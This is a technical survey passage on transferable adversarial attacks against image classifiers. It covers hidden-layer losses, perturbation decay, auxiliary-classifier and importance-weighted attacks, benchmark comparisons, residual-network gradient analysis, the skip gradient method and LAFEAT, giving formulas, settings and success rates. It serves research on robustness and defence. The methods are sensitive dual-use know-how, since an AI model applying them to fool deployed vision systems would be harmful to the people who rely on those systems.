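
The test used CIFAR-10 and two VGG-19 networks that shared their layers up to the targeted one. Among activation changes with similar projections on the guide, those that pointed further away from it raised the victim model's loss less. The Intermediate Level Attack produced changes with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 to the guide, an angle of roughly 26°. These did less damage than somewhat smaller changes that pointed exactly along the guide. But the experimenters apparently set many of the activation changes directly, so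 possibly no image within the perturbation budget produces the more damaging ones.

Simply requiring the disturbance to follow v would therefore not be enough, because the largest change that the pixels can produce in exactly that direction may be small. Li and colleagues instead combine the two stages. Write g for the part of the network after layer l. Their attack maximises

$$L\Big(g\big(h_l(x) + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,(h_l(x+d) - h_l(x))\big),\; y\Big)$$

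At each iteration, the attacker runs the network on the perturbed image up to layer l, divides the change in activations by γ, and runs the remaining layers on the result. With γ = 2, a perturbation that changes the activations by (2, 4) is scored by the loss from a change of (1, 2), so it scores well only if half the change still causes a high loss. The finished image keeps the full change, which has the same direction and twice the length. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary output-based attack.

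Because g is nonlinear, a change that is γ times longer doesn't necessarily cause a higher loss. Li and colleagues recommend a γ between 2 and 10, and 10 worked best among the values they tried on ImageNet.

Li and colleagues offer another explanation of why the method works. After a few steps, an ordinary attack has usually made the source model misclassify the input with high confidence, while the victim model still tends to predict the right class. The gradients of the two networks then differ, and further steps have less and less effect on the victim. Shrinking the change keeps the source model's predictions closer to the victim's. To support this explanation, they replaced parts of the source model's gradient with the corresponding parts from the victim in ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, and transfer improved considerably. The decay attack's gradients were also better aligned between the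 two networks than the ordinary attack's, especially after the first 20 iterations.

This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from avoiding drift. But in the experiment with shared layers, the decay attack disturbed the targeted layer less than the Intermediate Level Attack did and still raised the victim's loss more (to 4.54, compared with 4.08), so a larger disturbance is not always better.

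On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the source model and a budget of 8/255, the decay attack fooled 13 victim models on 57.1% of images on average. An improved version of the 2020 attack averaged 47.0% and an ordinary iterative attack 22.4%. Victim models with very different architectures were harder to fool. On Swin-B, a vision transformer, the decay attack succeeded on 26.9% of images and the ordinary attack on 5.2%. Adversarial training remained an effective defence for ResNet-50, reducing the success rate to 11.4% for the decay attack and 9.1% for the ordinary attack.

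### Attacking a classifier trained on the targeted layer

Training a classifier on the activations is another way to find which activation changes matter for a class. The linear-probe attack of Fort and Lakshminarayanan trains one linear classifier per layer. In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) instead train a separate small neural network for each class.

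In their Feature Distribution Attack, the auxiliary classifier g_{l,c} takes the activations of layer l and outputs the probability that the image belongs to class c. It has two hidden layers of 200 units each, and learns from ImageNet's training images while the source model stays frozen. To push an image towards a target class c, the attacker joins this classifier to the first l layers of the source model and maximises

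$$J = g_{l,c}\big(h_l(x+d)\big)$$

The attacker needs training images for the classifier but not the source model's later layers. In an untargeted attack, the attacker lowers the probability of the image's own class.

Inkawhich and colleagues also tried two additions to this loss. One subtracts the probability of the image's original class, with weights of 0.8 on the target and 0.2 on the original. The other adds a small reward for distance from the clean activations:

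$$J = g_{l,c}\big(h_l(x+d)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\|h_l(x+d) - h_l(x)\|_2}{\|h_l(x)\|_2}$$

The attacks used ResNet-50 to compute perturbations with a budget of 16/255 and a random target class for each image. The table shows the percentage of images that the victim model misclassified and the percentage it assigned to the target class.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121: error | DenseNet-121: target | VGG-19: error | VGG-19: target |
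|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the output | 20.2 | 0.5 | 22.4 | 0.3 |
| Momentum attack on the output | 44.3 | 2.9 | 46.7 | 1.3 |
| Feature Distribution Attack | 56.4 | 12.6 | 54.6 | 6.9 |
| … lowering the original class | 87.3 | 15.9 | 85.3 | 10.2 |
| … adding distance | 82.6 | 24.3 | 78.9 | 15.9 |

All three versions produced the target class much more often than the output-based attacks. In a smaller test with ten classes, they also succeeded much more often than the earlier Activation Attack, which moves towards a single image. A classifier trained on many images of a class probably gives a more reliable direction than a single image.

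The distance term roughly doubled the target success rate, although its weight η was only one millionth. A likely reason is that the distance term matters mainly once the classifier is almost certain of the target class, when the gradient of the classifier term nearly vanishes. Momentum attacks usually rescale each gradient to the same size, so even a tiny term can then determine the direction of the next step.

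A high output from the auxiliary classifier doesn't prove that the activations resemble those of the target class. The classifier has learned only to separate the activations of ordinary images, and unusual activations may fool it as easily as unusual pixels fool an image classifier. Part of the perturbation may therefore exploit only this particular small network. The whole perturbation can't do so, because the attack also transfers to victim models that contain no such classifier.

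The attacker needs a classifier for every class at every layer of interest, which is a practical drawback. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore ran most of their tests with ten classes, and trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes at only one layer each of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The classifiers can also be large. One at the end of ResNet-50's third stage would have about 40 million weights in its first layer (200,704 activations times 200 units).

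A multi-layer version of the attack uses classifiers at a set S of layers and adds up their log-probabilities:

$$J = \sum_{l \in S} \log g_{l,c}\big(h_l(x+d)\big)$$

Several classifiers must then classify the perturbation as the target class at once, so exploiting the quirks of just one should be less likely to succeed. The logarithm gives the most weight to layers where the target class is still improbable. The number of classifiers to train grows in proportion to the number of layers. LAFEAT, a later attack, also uses classifiers at hidden layers, but against the attacked network itself.

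### Weighting activations by importance

An attacker can also measure directly which activations in the source model support the correct class. The gradient of the class score s_y with respect to the activations shows how much the score would change if each activation rose slightly. Importance-based attacks use this gradient as their weights and reverse its sign to lower activations that support the class and raise those that count against it.

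The gradient for a single image reflects many accidental details of that image and of the source model. The Feature Importance-aware Attack therefore averages it over N altered copies of the image, T₁(x) to T_N(x):

$$w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial s_y}{\partial h_l}\bigg|_{T_n(x)}$$

Each copy of the image has random pixels masked out. An activation that matters for the class in most copies keeps a large weight, while accidental contributions tend to cancel out.

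Dispersion reduction doesn't take into account how later units use the activations, so it always flattens the activations 0, 1, 2 and 9 in the same way. If a later unit adds them up, its gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), and an importance-based attack would push all four down. If the unit subtracts the first three from the fourth, its gradient is (−1, −1, −1, 1), and the attack would push the first three up and the fourth down.

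Other attacks estimate importance differently. The Random Patch Attack masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels. The Neuron Attribution-based Attack adds up gradients along a path of inputs leading to the image. This can reveal an activation's contribution even if the gradient at the image is close to zero.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, change the altered copies. They argue that masking mostly disturbs an image's coarse content, which they call semantic, while convolutional networks also rely heavily on fine detail such as textures and edges, which they call abstract. Their method, SAFER, makes each copy in two steps:

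1. BlockMix divides the image into a 5×5 grid and replaces each block, with a probability of 10%, with a block from an image of another class. On average this replaces two or three of the 25 blocks.
2. Self-Mix converts the result into its spatial frequencies with a discrete cosine transform, which separates slow variations across the image from fine detail. It rotates this spectrum by a random angle of up to 45°, adds the rotated spectrum to the original at 40% strength, and converts the sum back into an image.

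SAFER averages the gradients over 30 such copies, scales the result to unit length, and then runs ten momentum steps on the weighted sum of activations. The copies serve only to compute the weights. (The published algorithm takes the gradient of the classification loss and then minimises the weighted sum. Taken literally, this would make the correct class more likely, so the authors presumably mean the gradient of the class score.)

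The table gives success rates, in per cent, with a 152-layer residual network as the source model and a budget of 16/255. The last column is for an Inception-ResNet trained on adversarial examples from other networks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack on the output | 52.6 | 50.3 | 12.0 |
| Feature Importance-aware Attack | 80.6 | 75.9 | 34.0 |
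| Random Patch Attack | 81.4 | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| Neuron Attribution-based Attack | 83.9 | 78.7 | 43.5 |
| SAFER | 87.1 | 83.3 | 44.9 |

All the importance-based attacks do far better than the output-based one and differ much less from each other. Luo and colleagues also tested the two steps separately, using Inception-v3 as the source model. Averaged over seven victim models, the success rate was 48.6% with BlockMix alone, 60.8% with Self-Mix alone and 66.1% with both. Random pixel masking, as in the Feature Importance-aware Attack, reached 59.7% on the same victims. Only the combination was clearly better than masking, while Self-Mix alone was about as good and BlockMix alone was worse.

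These results show that the altered copies give better weights, but Luo and colleagues didn't measure whether the final perturbation disrupts textures more than other attacks do. Their preliminary experiment also doesn't isolate fine detail very well. Adding noise to the high frequencies of the copies helped more as the noisy region grew, but the largest region covered 64% of the spectrum and so included many intermediate frequencies.

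### How the attacks rank in a common test

Each of these papers reports that its own method beats the earlier ones, but the papers usually differ in their source models, budgets and numbers of steps. The February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares the methods under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images, perturbations computed on ResNet-50, a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. It tests the perturbed images on eight ordinary networks, including ResNet-50 itself, and on five defences. The table shows success rates in per cent, with the averages as Wang and colleagues print them.

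| Attack | Source of guidance | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbox Feature-driven Attack | Importance | 94.1 | 84.8 | 71.6 |
| Pixel2Feature Attack | Importance | 97.9 | 84.0 | 69.3 |
| Perturbation decay | Direction | 87.4 | 72.2 | 63.3 |
| Random Patch Attack | Importance | 85.8 | 76.3 | 59.5 |
| Neuron Attribution-based Attack | Importance | 61.6 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
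| Feature Importance-aware Attack | Importance | 71.2 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| Momentum attack on the output | None | 57.9 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Intermediate Level Attack | Direction | 68.7 | 33.4 | 37.7 |
| Li and colleagues (2020) | Direction | 63.6 | 21.7 | 36.8 |

The two leading methods build on importance weights. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack computes its weights from the intermediate images of an iterative attack, much as Li and colleagues' 2020 method uses every step to set its direction. It then suppresses activations that seem specific to the source model and strengthens those more likely to matter for other networks. The Pixel2Feature Attack first uses importance to edit the activations directly, then looks for pixel changes that reproduce the edited activations.

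Neither family is consistently better, since importance-based attacks appear both at the top and near the bottom. The order of the five lowest rows means little, because some of the printed averages don't match the individual results. The individual results average 39.4% for the Intermediate Level Attack, which would put it above the momentum attack, and 41.0% for the Feature Importance-aware Attack.

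The poor results of some older methods are more surprising. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, the Neuron Attribution-based Attack raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 50.3% to 78.7%. In the benchmark it reaches only 61.6%, compared with 57.9% for the momentum attack, even though three researchers worked on both papers. It also fools ResNet-50 itself on only 84.7% of images, while most attacks in the benchmark exceed 95%. The source models differ, and the choice of layer, which strongly affects all of these attacks, may not suit ResNet-50 equally well in each case. Ten steps may also be too few, since Li and colleagues ran both the Intermediate Level Attack and their 2020 method for 100 steps, until the success rates levelled off. A low rank in the benchmark is therefore weak evidence against a method, while perturbation decay has done well in both settings.

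The benchmark's ranking of hidden-layer losses doesn't include SAFER or the Feature Distribution Attack, so the evidence for SAFER is limited to comparisons with three older attacks in its own paper. The Feature Distribution Attack is harder to compare with the others because its main results are for making the network predict a chosen class, while any error counts as a success in the table above.

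The benchmark also includes more effective ways to improve transfer than changing the loss. The best method that changes the loss averages 71.6%, as shown in the table, compared with 77.5% for the best that refines the gradient steps, 86.4% for the best that modifies or retrains the source model, and 91.2% for the best that randomly transforms the input. An attacker can combine these approaches with a hidden-layer loss, though the benchmark doesn't test such combinations. When Luo and colleagues added random input transformations to SAFER and the three older importance-based attacks, SAFER still performed best. Li and colleagues report their highest average success rate for perturbation decay on ImageNet, 63.2% at 8/255, from combining it with random resizing and padding of the image at each step.

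## How a perturbation travels through residual blocks

The damage from a hidden-layer attack depends partly on whether the blocks after the targeted layer amplify or cancel the perturbation. When the perturbation is small, a linear approximation describes how it travels both before and after the targeted layer.

### The linear approximation

Let δ_l = h_l(x+d) − h_l(x) be the change that a perturbation d causes in the numbers entering block l. The block adds F_l to its input, so the change that leaves it is

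$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + F_l\big(h_l(x)+\delta_l\big) - F_l\big(h_l(x)\big) \approx (I + J_l)\,\delta_l$$

Here J_l is the Jacobian of F_l at the clean image. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output of F_l changes with the j-th input. The identity matrix I comes from the shortcut, which copies δ_l to the block's output.

Write A for the Jacobian of the layers before the first block. Applying the approximation block by block gives the change at layer l:

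$$\delta_l \approx (I+J_{l-1})\cdots(I+J_2)(I+J_1)\,A\,d$$

The remaining blocks then carry this change to the output. Let s be a score the attacker wants to raise, such as the score of a wrong class minus that of the right one, and let c be its gradient with respect to the output of the last block, n. Then

$$\Delta s \approx c^{\top}(I+J_n)\cdots(I+J_l)\,\delta_l$$

Khrulkov and Oseledets based an attack on this approximation in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). They looked for a single perturbation that works on many images, and chose the one that the Jacobian from the pixels to a hidden layer stretches most. If we measure the changes to the pixels and the hidden layer by Euclidean length, this perturbation is the Jacobian's top singular vector, and the top singular value is the factor by which its length grows. *Sparse and Transferable Universal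 Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adapted the method to perturbations that leave most pixels unchanged. Both attacks work only if the error at the hidden layer also changes the prediction.

### What the identity path does

Multiplying out two blocks shows the routes that a change can take:

$$(I+J_2)(I+J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$$

A perturbation that reaches two consecutive residual blocks can follow both shortcuts, pass through the layers of either block alone, or pass through the layers of both, which makes four routes. The 16 blocks in ResNet-50 give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, routes. A network without shortcuts has only one route, which passes through every layer.

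Suppose for simplicity that each block has one input and one output, and that J is the same in all 16 blocks. If J = 0.1, the change grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁶, or about 4.6. If J = −0.1, each block partly cancels the change, and only 19% of it remains after the last block. If J = 0, the change passes through unaltered. Without the shortcuts, J = 0.1 would shrink it to 10⁻¹⁶ of its original size. The identity path keeps a small perturbation from vanishing just because the blocks respond weakly to it, but the perturbation can still shrink if the blocks partly cancel it.

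With many activations, a perturbation's growth also depends on its direction. Suppose that I + J_1 = diag(3, 1/3), which triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three. If the next block has the same matrix, a change in the first coordinate grows ninefold. If the next block instead has diag(1/3, 3), the two blocks together leave every change as it was, even though each block can triple the length of some change. Multiplying the blocks' largest stretching factors together therefore gives only an upper limit on growth. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) use such a limit for each layer of a small network without shortcuts, and describe a layer whose largest factor exceeds 1 as amplifying the perturbation. But such a layer amplifies only perturbations that point in suitable directions.

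A change made early passes through more blocks than one made late, but it doesn't necessarily have a larger effect on the output. The product of the blocks' Jacobians may amplify, preserve or weaken it, as Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) caution in *AG-REPA*, a paper on a residual transformer that generates audio. In their model, though, switching off any of the first three layers had a consistently large effect on the output.

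The identity path in ResNet-50 also does not always carry a perturbation through unchanged. The ReLU after each addition erases small changes to any activation that it has set to zero, and the learned projection at the start of each stage can itself stretch or shrink the perturbation. *Residual Alignment* (2024) measures the singular values of J for the blocks of trained residual networks.

### Moving the layer and moving the output

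The input perturbation that moves a hidden layer furthest may not be the one that moves the output furthest. For example, a network might have two inputs, a first block with the Jacobian I + J = diag(3, 1), and an output equal to 0.1 times the first activation plus 2 times the second. A change (d₁, d₂) to the input then moves the activations by (3d₁, d₂) and the output by 0.3d₁ + 2d₂. The table compares the input changes of Euclidean length 1 that move the hidden layer and the output furthest.

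| Aim | Change to the input | Distance the layer moves | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the layer furthest | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Move the output furthest | (0.15, 0.99) | 1.08 | 2.02 |

The attack on the hidden layer moves that layer's activations almost three times as far but changes the output by less than a sixth as much. It uses the whole perturbation budget on the coordinate that the block amplifies, which has little effect on the output.

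A distance loss also ignores the sign of the change. Pixel budgets usually limit each coordinate separately. If d₁ and d₂ can each range from −1 to 1, all four corners, (±1, ±1), move the layer by 3.16, but they change the output by 2.3, 1.7, −1.7 or −2.3. Which corner PGD reaches depends only on its random starting point. If the output is the margin by which a wrong class leads, the two corners that lower the output make the network more certain of the right answer. This risk is smaller with 1,000 classes, because a change that lowers the score of one wrong class may raise the score of another.

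Weighting the activations by their effect on the output removes the problem. Maximising w · h with w = (0.1, 2) is exactly the same as attacking the output. In a deep network, if w is the gradient of the score with respect to the targeted layer, the chain rule gives w · h the same pixel gradient as the score, so the attack matches an ordinary one as long as the linear approximation holds. The importance-based attacks can differ from an ordinary attack because they average w over altered images and then keep it fixed while the perturbation grows.

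Khrulkov and Oseledets found a similar mismatch in real networks. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, perturbations built from layers with higher singular values did not necessarily fool the network on more images, and layers nearer the input seemed to work better than late ones. However, layers differ in scale, so comparing their singular values might be misleading even if a larger change at any given layer always did more harm.

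While the approximation holds, a white-box attacker, who knows all the network's weights, cannot change the chosen score more by using a hidden-layer loss than by attacking that score directly with the same budget. This fits the experiments of Ghose and colleagues, in which PGD on the output did more damage to ResNet-50 than their label-free attack. A hidden-layer loss can still be useful if the attacker lacks access to the later layers, wants the perturbation to transfer, or has a budget large enough for the approximation to fail.

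### Where the approximation fails

The Jacobians J_l are evaluated at the clean image x. As the perturbation d grows, some ReLUs switch on or off, which changes J_l. The formula becomes exact if J_l is replaced with its average over the straight line from h_l(x) to h_l(x+d). The linear approximation is good when this average is close to J_l at x.

At ordinary perturbation budgets, the gradient often changes enough along the perturbation to make a linear approximation of the network inaccurate. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, attacked residual and densely connected networks with a single gradient step of up to 64/255. The success rate fell as the step grew from 4/255 to 16/255. If the gradient had stayed the same along the step, a longer step in the same direction would have done more damage. Sabour and colleagues' matching attack also got much closer to the guide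 image's activations in the real network than in a linear approximation of it.

PGD works better because it recalculates the Jacobians after every step, so each step relies on the approximation only over a short distance. Each step is still only locally optimal.

### Measured growth with depth

Measuring how far activations move avoids the approximation altogether, since it takes only one run on the clean image and one on the perturbed image. But comparing the distances between layers requires a common unit. One solution is to divide by the size of the clean activations, which gives the relative perturbation:

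$$r_l = \frac{\|h_l(x+d)-h_l(x)\|}{\|h_l(x)\|}$$

A relative perturbation of 0.1 means that the perturbation is a tenth as long as the clean activations. This ratio can fall from block to block in a residual network even while the perturbation itself grows. For example, if a block lengthens the perturbation from 1 to 1.5 and the clean activations from 10 to 20, the relative perturbation drops from 0.1 to 0.075.

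In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, Steinberg and Munro (2022) used a different unit, the average distance between the activations of two clean images at the same layer. A distance of 1 means that the perturbation moved an image's activations by as much as the activations of two clean images differ on average.

Steinberg and Munro trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 to 92.7% accuracy and attacked the 9,267 test images that it classified correctly. A single gradient step of 3/255 fooled the network on 83.2% of these images, and ten smaller steps within the same limit fooled it on 99.7%. A third attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and it succeeded on every image. Using only the successful attacks, they compared clean and perturbed activations at ten points from the input to the predicted label.

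The average deviation mostly grew with depth for all three attacks. It fell between the pooled activations and the class scores, perhaps because the final linear layer turns 512 numbers into ten and discards any part of the change that doesn't affect the scores. The ten-step attack produced the smoothest growth. The Carlini–Wagner attack disturbed the hidden layers least, and its deviation jumped at the final step, from class scores to a single predicted label. Growth at that step is unavoidable, because the attack changed the predicted label of every image in the comparison.

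Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022) got a different pattern with the relative perturbation. Their *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework* sets out a procedure for finding vulnerable layers:

1. Train the network normally and attack it with PGD.
2. Compute the relative perturbation at every layer that has weights, for a sample of images.
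3. List the layers whose relative perturbation exceeds the overall average by a chosen number of standard deviations.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the procedure selected the second layer of a wide residual network, where the relative perturbation was highest. For VGG-19, the paper names the first layer in one place and the second in another. Random noise produced smaller relative perturbations than the attacks did, but with a similar pattern across the layers of a VGG network. A high value may therefore reflect how a layer responds to any disturbance of the pixels rather than a weakness specific to attacks.

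Khalooei and colleagues also tested whether the listed layers matter for defence, by adding those layers' relative perturbation to the loss during adversarial training. On a toy problem with two-dimensional points, using the layer their procedure had picked raised accuracy under a large one-step attack from 81.3% to 84.0%. Using each of two other layers instead gave 80.7% and 81.5%. On CIFAR-10 the benefit was small. The wide residual network's accuracy rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points across five perturbation budgets, and the reported improvement of 7.55% is the sum of those five changes. At a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 48.2%. These tests used a one-step attack, so they don't show how the network would perform against PGD.

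Both studies measured how the hidden layers responded to attacks on the output. The results show how an ordinary perturbation travels through the network, but not how far an attacker could shift each layer's activations by targeting that layer.

### How the norm and the scale change the ranking

Steinberg and Munro found the largest deviations in late layers, while Khalooei and colleagues found them in early layers. This may be because they measured deviations in different units, although the networks and attacks also differed. Suppose two clean images have activations (10, 0) and (10, 2) at layer P, and (4, 0) and (0, 4) at layer Q. An attack moves the first image's activations by a distance of 1 at both layers. The activations at P are large but nearly the same for both images.

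| | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Change divided by the size of the clean activations | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Change divided by the distance between the images | 0.50 | 0.18 |

Q looks more exposed when judged by relative perturbation, but P does by Steinberg and Munro's measure. Neither result is wrong, but the distance between images is probably the better guide to whether later layers could confuse one image with another, though even that depends on the direction of the change.

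The choice of norm matters because some perturbations spread over many activations and others are concentrated in a few. Suppose an attack changes all 802,816 activations at the end of ResNet-50's first stage by 0.01 each, and 1,000 of those at the end of the last stage by 0.2 each. The Euclidean length of the change is 9.0 in the first stage and 6.3 in the last, so the first stage seems to have changed more. But the largest change to any single activation is twenty times as large in the last stage.

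Even the relative perturbation depends on the arbitrary scale of each channel. Multiplying a channel by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves the network's output unchanged. (In a residual network, the rescaling must be consistent throughout a stage, because the blocks share the shortcut.) If the clean activations are (1, 1) and the attack adds 0.1 to the first, the relative perturbation is 7%. Rescaling the first channel changes the activations to (10, 1) and the added amount to 1, which raises the relative perturbation to 10%.

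Some measures of a perturbation's effect don't depend on the overall scale of a layer's activations. Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, gave each attacked image the class of its nearest clean neighbour at a given layer. Multiplying all of the layer's activations by the same number doesn't change which neighbour is nearest. In VGG-16, with handwritten digits and a very large perturbation budget of 0.3 of the pixel range, this method's accuracy fell from 69% at layer 4 to 45% at layer 7, 26% at layer 10 and 23% at layer 13. On clean images it was at least 95% at all four layers. This supports the view that damage builds up with depth, although VGG-16 has no shortcuts. A linear probe's accuracy under attack is a similar measure.

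### Favouring the gradient through the shortcuts

The Jacobians that carry a perturbation forward also carry the gradient back to the pixels. Wu and colleagues use this to improve transfer. Their skip gradient method, an attack on the output, runs the network as usual but multiplies the gradient by a factor γ between 0 and 1 whenever it passes back through a block's layers:

$$\nabla_x s \;\;\text{becomes}\;\; A^{\top}(I+\gamma J_1)^{\top}\cdots(I+\gamma J_n)^{\top}c$$

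The gradient through the shortcuts keeps its full strength. For two blocks, the product expands to I + γJ₁ + γJ₂ + γ²J₂J₁, so a path through the layers of k blocks is weighted by γᵏ. With γ = 0.5, a path through the layers of three blocks contributes an eighth of its usual amount. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary gradient. The method adds almost no computation, and attackers can combine it with momentum or random transformations of the image.

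The idea came from an experiment with an 18-layer residual network as the source model and VGG-19 as the victim. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, an iterative attack fooled VGG-19 on 52.5% of images. Blocking the gradient through the layers of the last two blocks, so that it flowed back only along their shortcuts, raised the success rate to 62.1%.

Wu and colleagues then applied the method to whole networks. The table shows success rates (%) against Inception-v3, using ten steps, γ = 0.5 and the same budget.

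| Source model | Residual blocks | PGD | PGD with the skip gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.8 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 23.0 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.6 | 44.8 |

Transfer improved for every source model. Wu and colleagues conclude that more shortcuts make perturbations more transferable, but the evidence for this is mixed. ResNet-34 gained more than ResNet-50, although both have the same number of blocks. Against VGG-19, ordinary PGD transferred less well from the deeper residual networks.

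Stronger decay worked better still. With γ = 0.2, perturbations from ResNet-152 fooled VGG-19 on 79.9% of images, compared with 45.0% for PGD without decay, and fooled Inception-v3 on 57.2%. The best γ depended mainly on the source model, so an attacker can choose it by testing on any other network. On ResNet-152 itself, PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images with or without decay.

Even against the source model, ResNet-152, a single step using the altered gradient worked better than one using the true gradient. At a budget of 16/255, it fooled the model on 76.9% of images, compared with 71.5% for the true gradient. The true gradient did as well or better only at budgets below about 2/255, which is expected if the linear approximation holds only for very small changes. As the step gets longer, the gradient through the blocks' layers seems to lose accuracy faster than the gradient through the shortcuts.

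Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked on the original method, extended it in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*. They also applied it to MFAA, a recent hidden-layer attack that combines the activations of several layers. With ResNet-50 as the source model and γ = 0.6, MFAA's success rate rose from 90.1% to 93.3% on VGG-16 and from 57.1% to 69.5% on Inception-v4. A hidden-layer loss doesn't depend on the blocks after the deepest layer it uses, so these gains suggest that weakening the gradient in earlier blocks also helps.

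The method helped less against three adversarially trained networks, raising PGD's success rate from 21.3% to 22.4%, from 8.8% to 11.0% and from 4.0% to 4.5%.

The reason the method works is less certain. Wu and colleagues believe that the shortcuts expose low-level information that different networks share. But in the 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues found that a similar decay helps on Inception-v3, which has parallel routes of different lengths but no shortcuts. Weakening the gradient at every convolution raised PGD's success rate on VGG-16 from 29.7% to 45.4%. The advantage may therefore come from short routes in general, of which the identity path is the shortest. Some of the gradient through the blocks' layers is still necessary, because transfer gets worse when the gradient flows only through the shortcuts.

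## Damage to the attacked network, by depth of the targeted layer

The direct way to compare depths is to attack one layer at a time with the same pixel budget and run the perturbed images through the whole network. Two groups did this and reached different conclusions. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) found that attacks on hidden layers can carry through to the network's final answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) found that such attacks mostly fool layers near the target. They built a defence on this finding, but other researchers later largely broke it.

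### Single-layer attacks on wide residual networks

Yu and colleagues give each residual block a linear classifier whose only input is each channel's average over all positions. Their single-layer attack runs PGD on the cross-entropy loss of one of these classifiers.

One illustration of the attack uses WideResNet-32-10, a residual network with ten times the usual number of channels, trained on CIFAR-10 without any defence. The attack ran for ten steps against the 17th convolutional layer, roughly halfway through the network, on images of aeroplanes. The most active channels for clean and perturbed images were then compared at six layers, from the 1st to the 31st. The differences grew in the deeper layers, and the network misclassified the perturbed images. The published figure highlights layer 17 only because it is the layer under attack. The illustration doesn't compare it with other targets,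 so it doesn't show that layer 17 is especially weak.

PGD on the output already reduces an undefended network's accuracy to almost nothing, which makes it hard to compare target layers. Yu and colleagues learned more from seven defended networks, whose designers had reported high accuracy under PGD. Several of the defences are variants of adversarial training. One of them, feature scattering, trains on images perturbed to move the activations as far as possible from their clean values.

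In each network, Yu and colleagues ran 100 attack steps against one residual block at a time, going back as far as the seventh from the end, and measured the accuracy of the final output. Some of the networks that withstood PGD failed badly under these attacks. They were surprised that even perturbations computed at an early block transferred well to the final classification. Wide residual networks commonly have 12 or 15 blocks, so the earliest block attacked would be near the middle.

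A hidden-layer loss can do more damage than a direct attack on the output only where the linear approximation fails. In the defended networks, it probably fails because training can flatten the output loss around each image without flattening the activations in the same way. PGD on the output then has little gradient to follow, and may miss a damaging perturbation that the gradient of a hidden classifier would lead to. A better search on the output could in principle have found that perturbation, since it is within the pixel budget. The experiment therefore shows a weakness in PGD as a test of these defences, but gives less evidence about whether one layer is inherently more fragile than another.

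### Combining a hidden layer with the output

The full LAFEAT attack uses one hidden classifier and the network's output together. Write z_o for the output's class scores and z_l for those of the classifier at layer l. Let σ_o and σ_l be the lead of the correct class over the best wrong class in each. The attack maximises the cross-entropy of the combined scores

$$z = \beta\,\frac{z_o}{\sigma_o} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{z_l}{\sigma_l}$$

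Dividing by the lead puts the two sets of scores on the same scale. Suppose the output gives the correct class 20 and the best wrong class 10, while the hidden classifier gives them 4 and 2. In a plain average, the output would contribute five times as much. After dividing by the leads, 10 and 2, both contribute 2 and 1. The division also helps with very confident networks, whose cross-entropy gradients can become too small for the computer's number format.

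At each step the attack does the following:

1. If the output is already wrong, stop.
2. If the hidden classifier is already wrong, set β to 1 and attack only the output.
3. Otherwise, change the pixels along the sign of the gradient of the combined loss, using momentum and a step size that shrinks steadily to zero.

The second rule matters because fooling the hidden classifier is only a way to change the network's output. Once that classifier has failed, disturbing the layer further may have no effect on the output.

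To choose which layer to attack, Yu and colleagues tried each block in turn with β = ½. The penultimate residual block worked best in most of the defended networks, so they suggest skipping the search to save time. The exception they describe is a network trained with prototype conformity loss, a term added to the training loss to make the network's response smoother. Its most vulnerable block was the sixth from the end.

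LAFEAT did more damage than AutoAttack, the suite of four attacks that RobustBench uses, when it ran for 100 steps with six values of β and tried every wrong class as a target. It also needed fewer runs of the network in the worst case. Yu and colleagues credit the hidden layers with making the attack converge faster. But LAFEAT also rescales the scores and changes the step sizes, so the comparison with AutoAttack doesn't isolate the contribution of the hidden layers.

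### Where an attack on the output becomes visible

Fort and Lakshminarayanan first tested how an ordinary attack affects the hidden layers. They adapted an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 to CIFAR-10 and trained a linear probe at each of 54 points along the network. They then ran 128 attacks on the final output, each targeting a particular wrong class with a budget of 8/255, and recorded every probe's predictions for the perturbed images.

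On clean images, the probes' accuracy rises from layer to layer. Under attack, it is only slightly lower at most depths but collapses in the last few layers. The probability of the attacker's chosen class also rises only at the very end. If the attack makes the network classify a photograph of a dog as a car, most of the probes still classify it as a dog.

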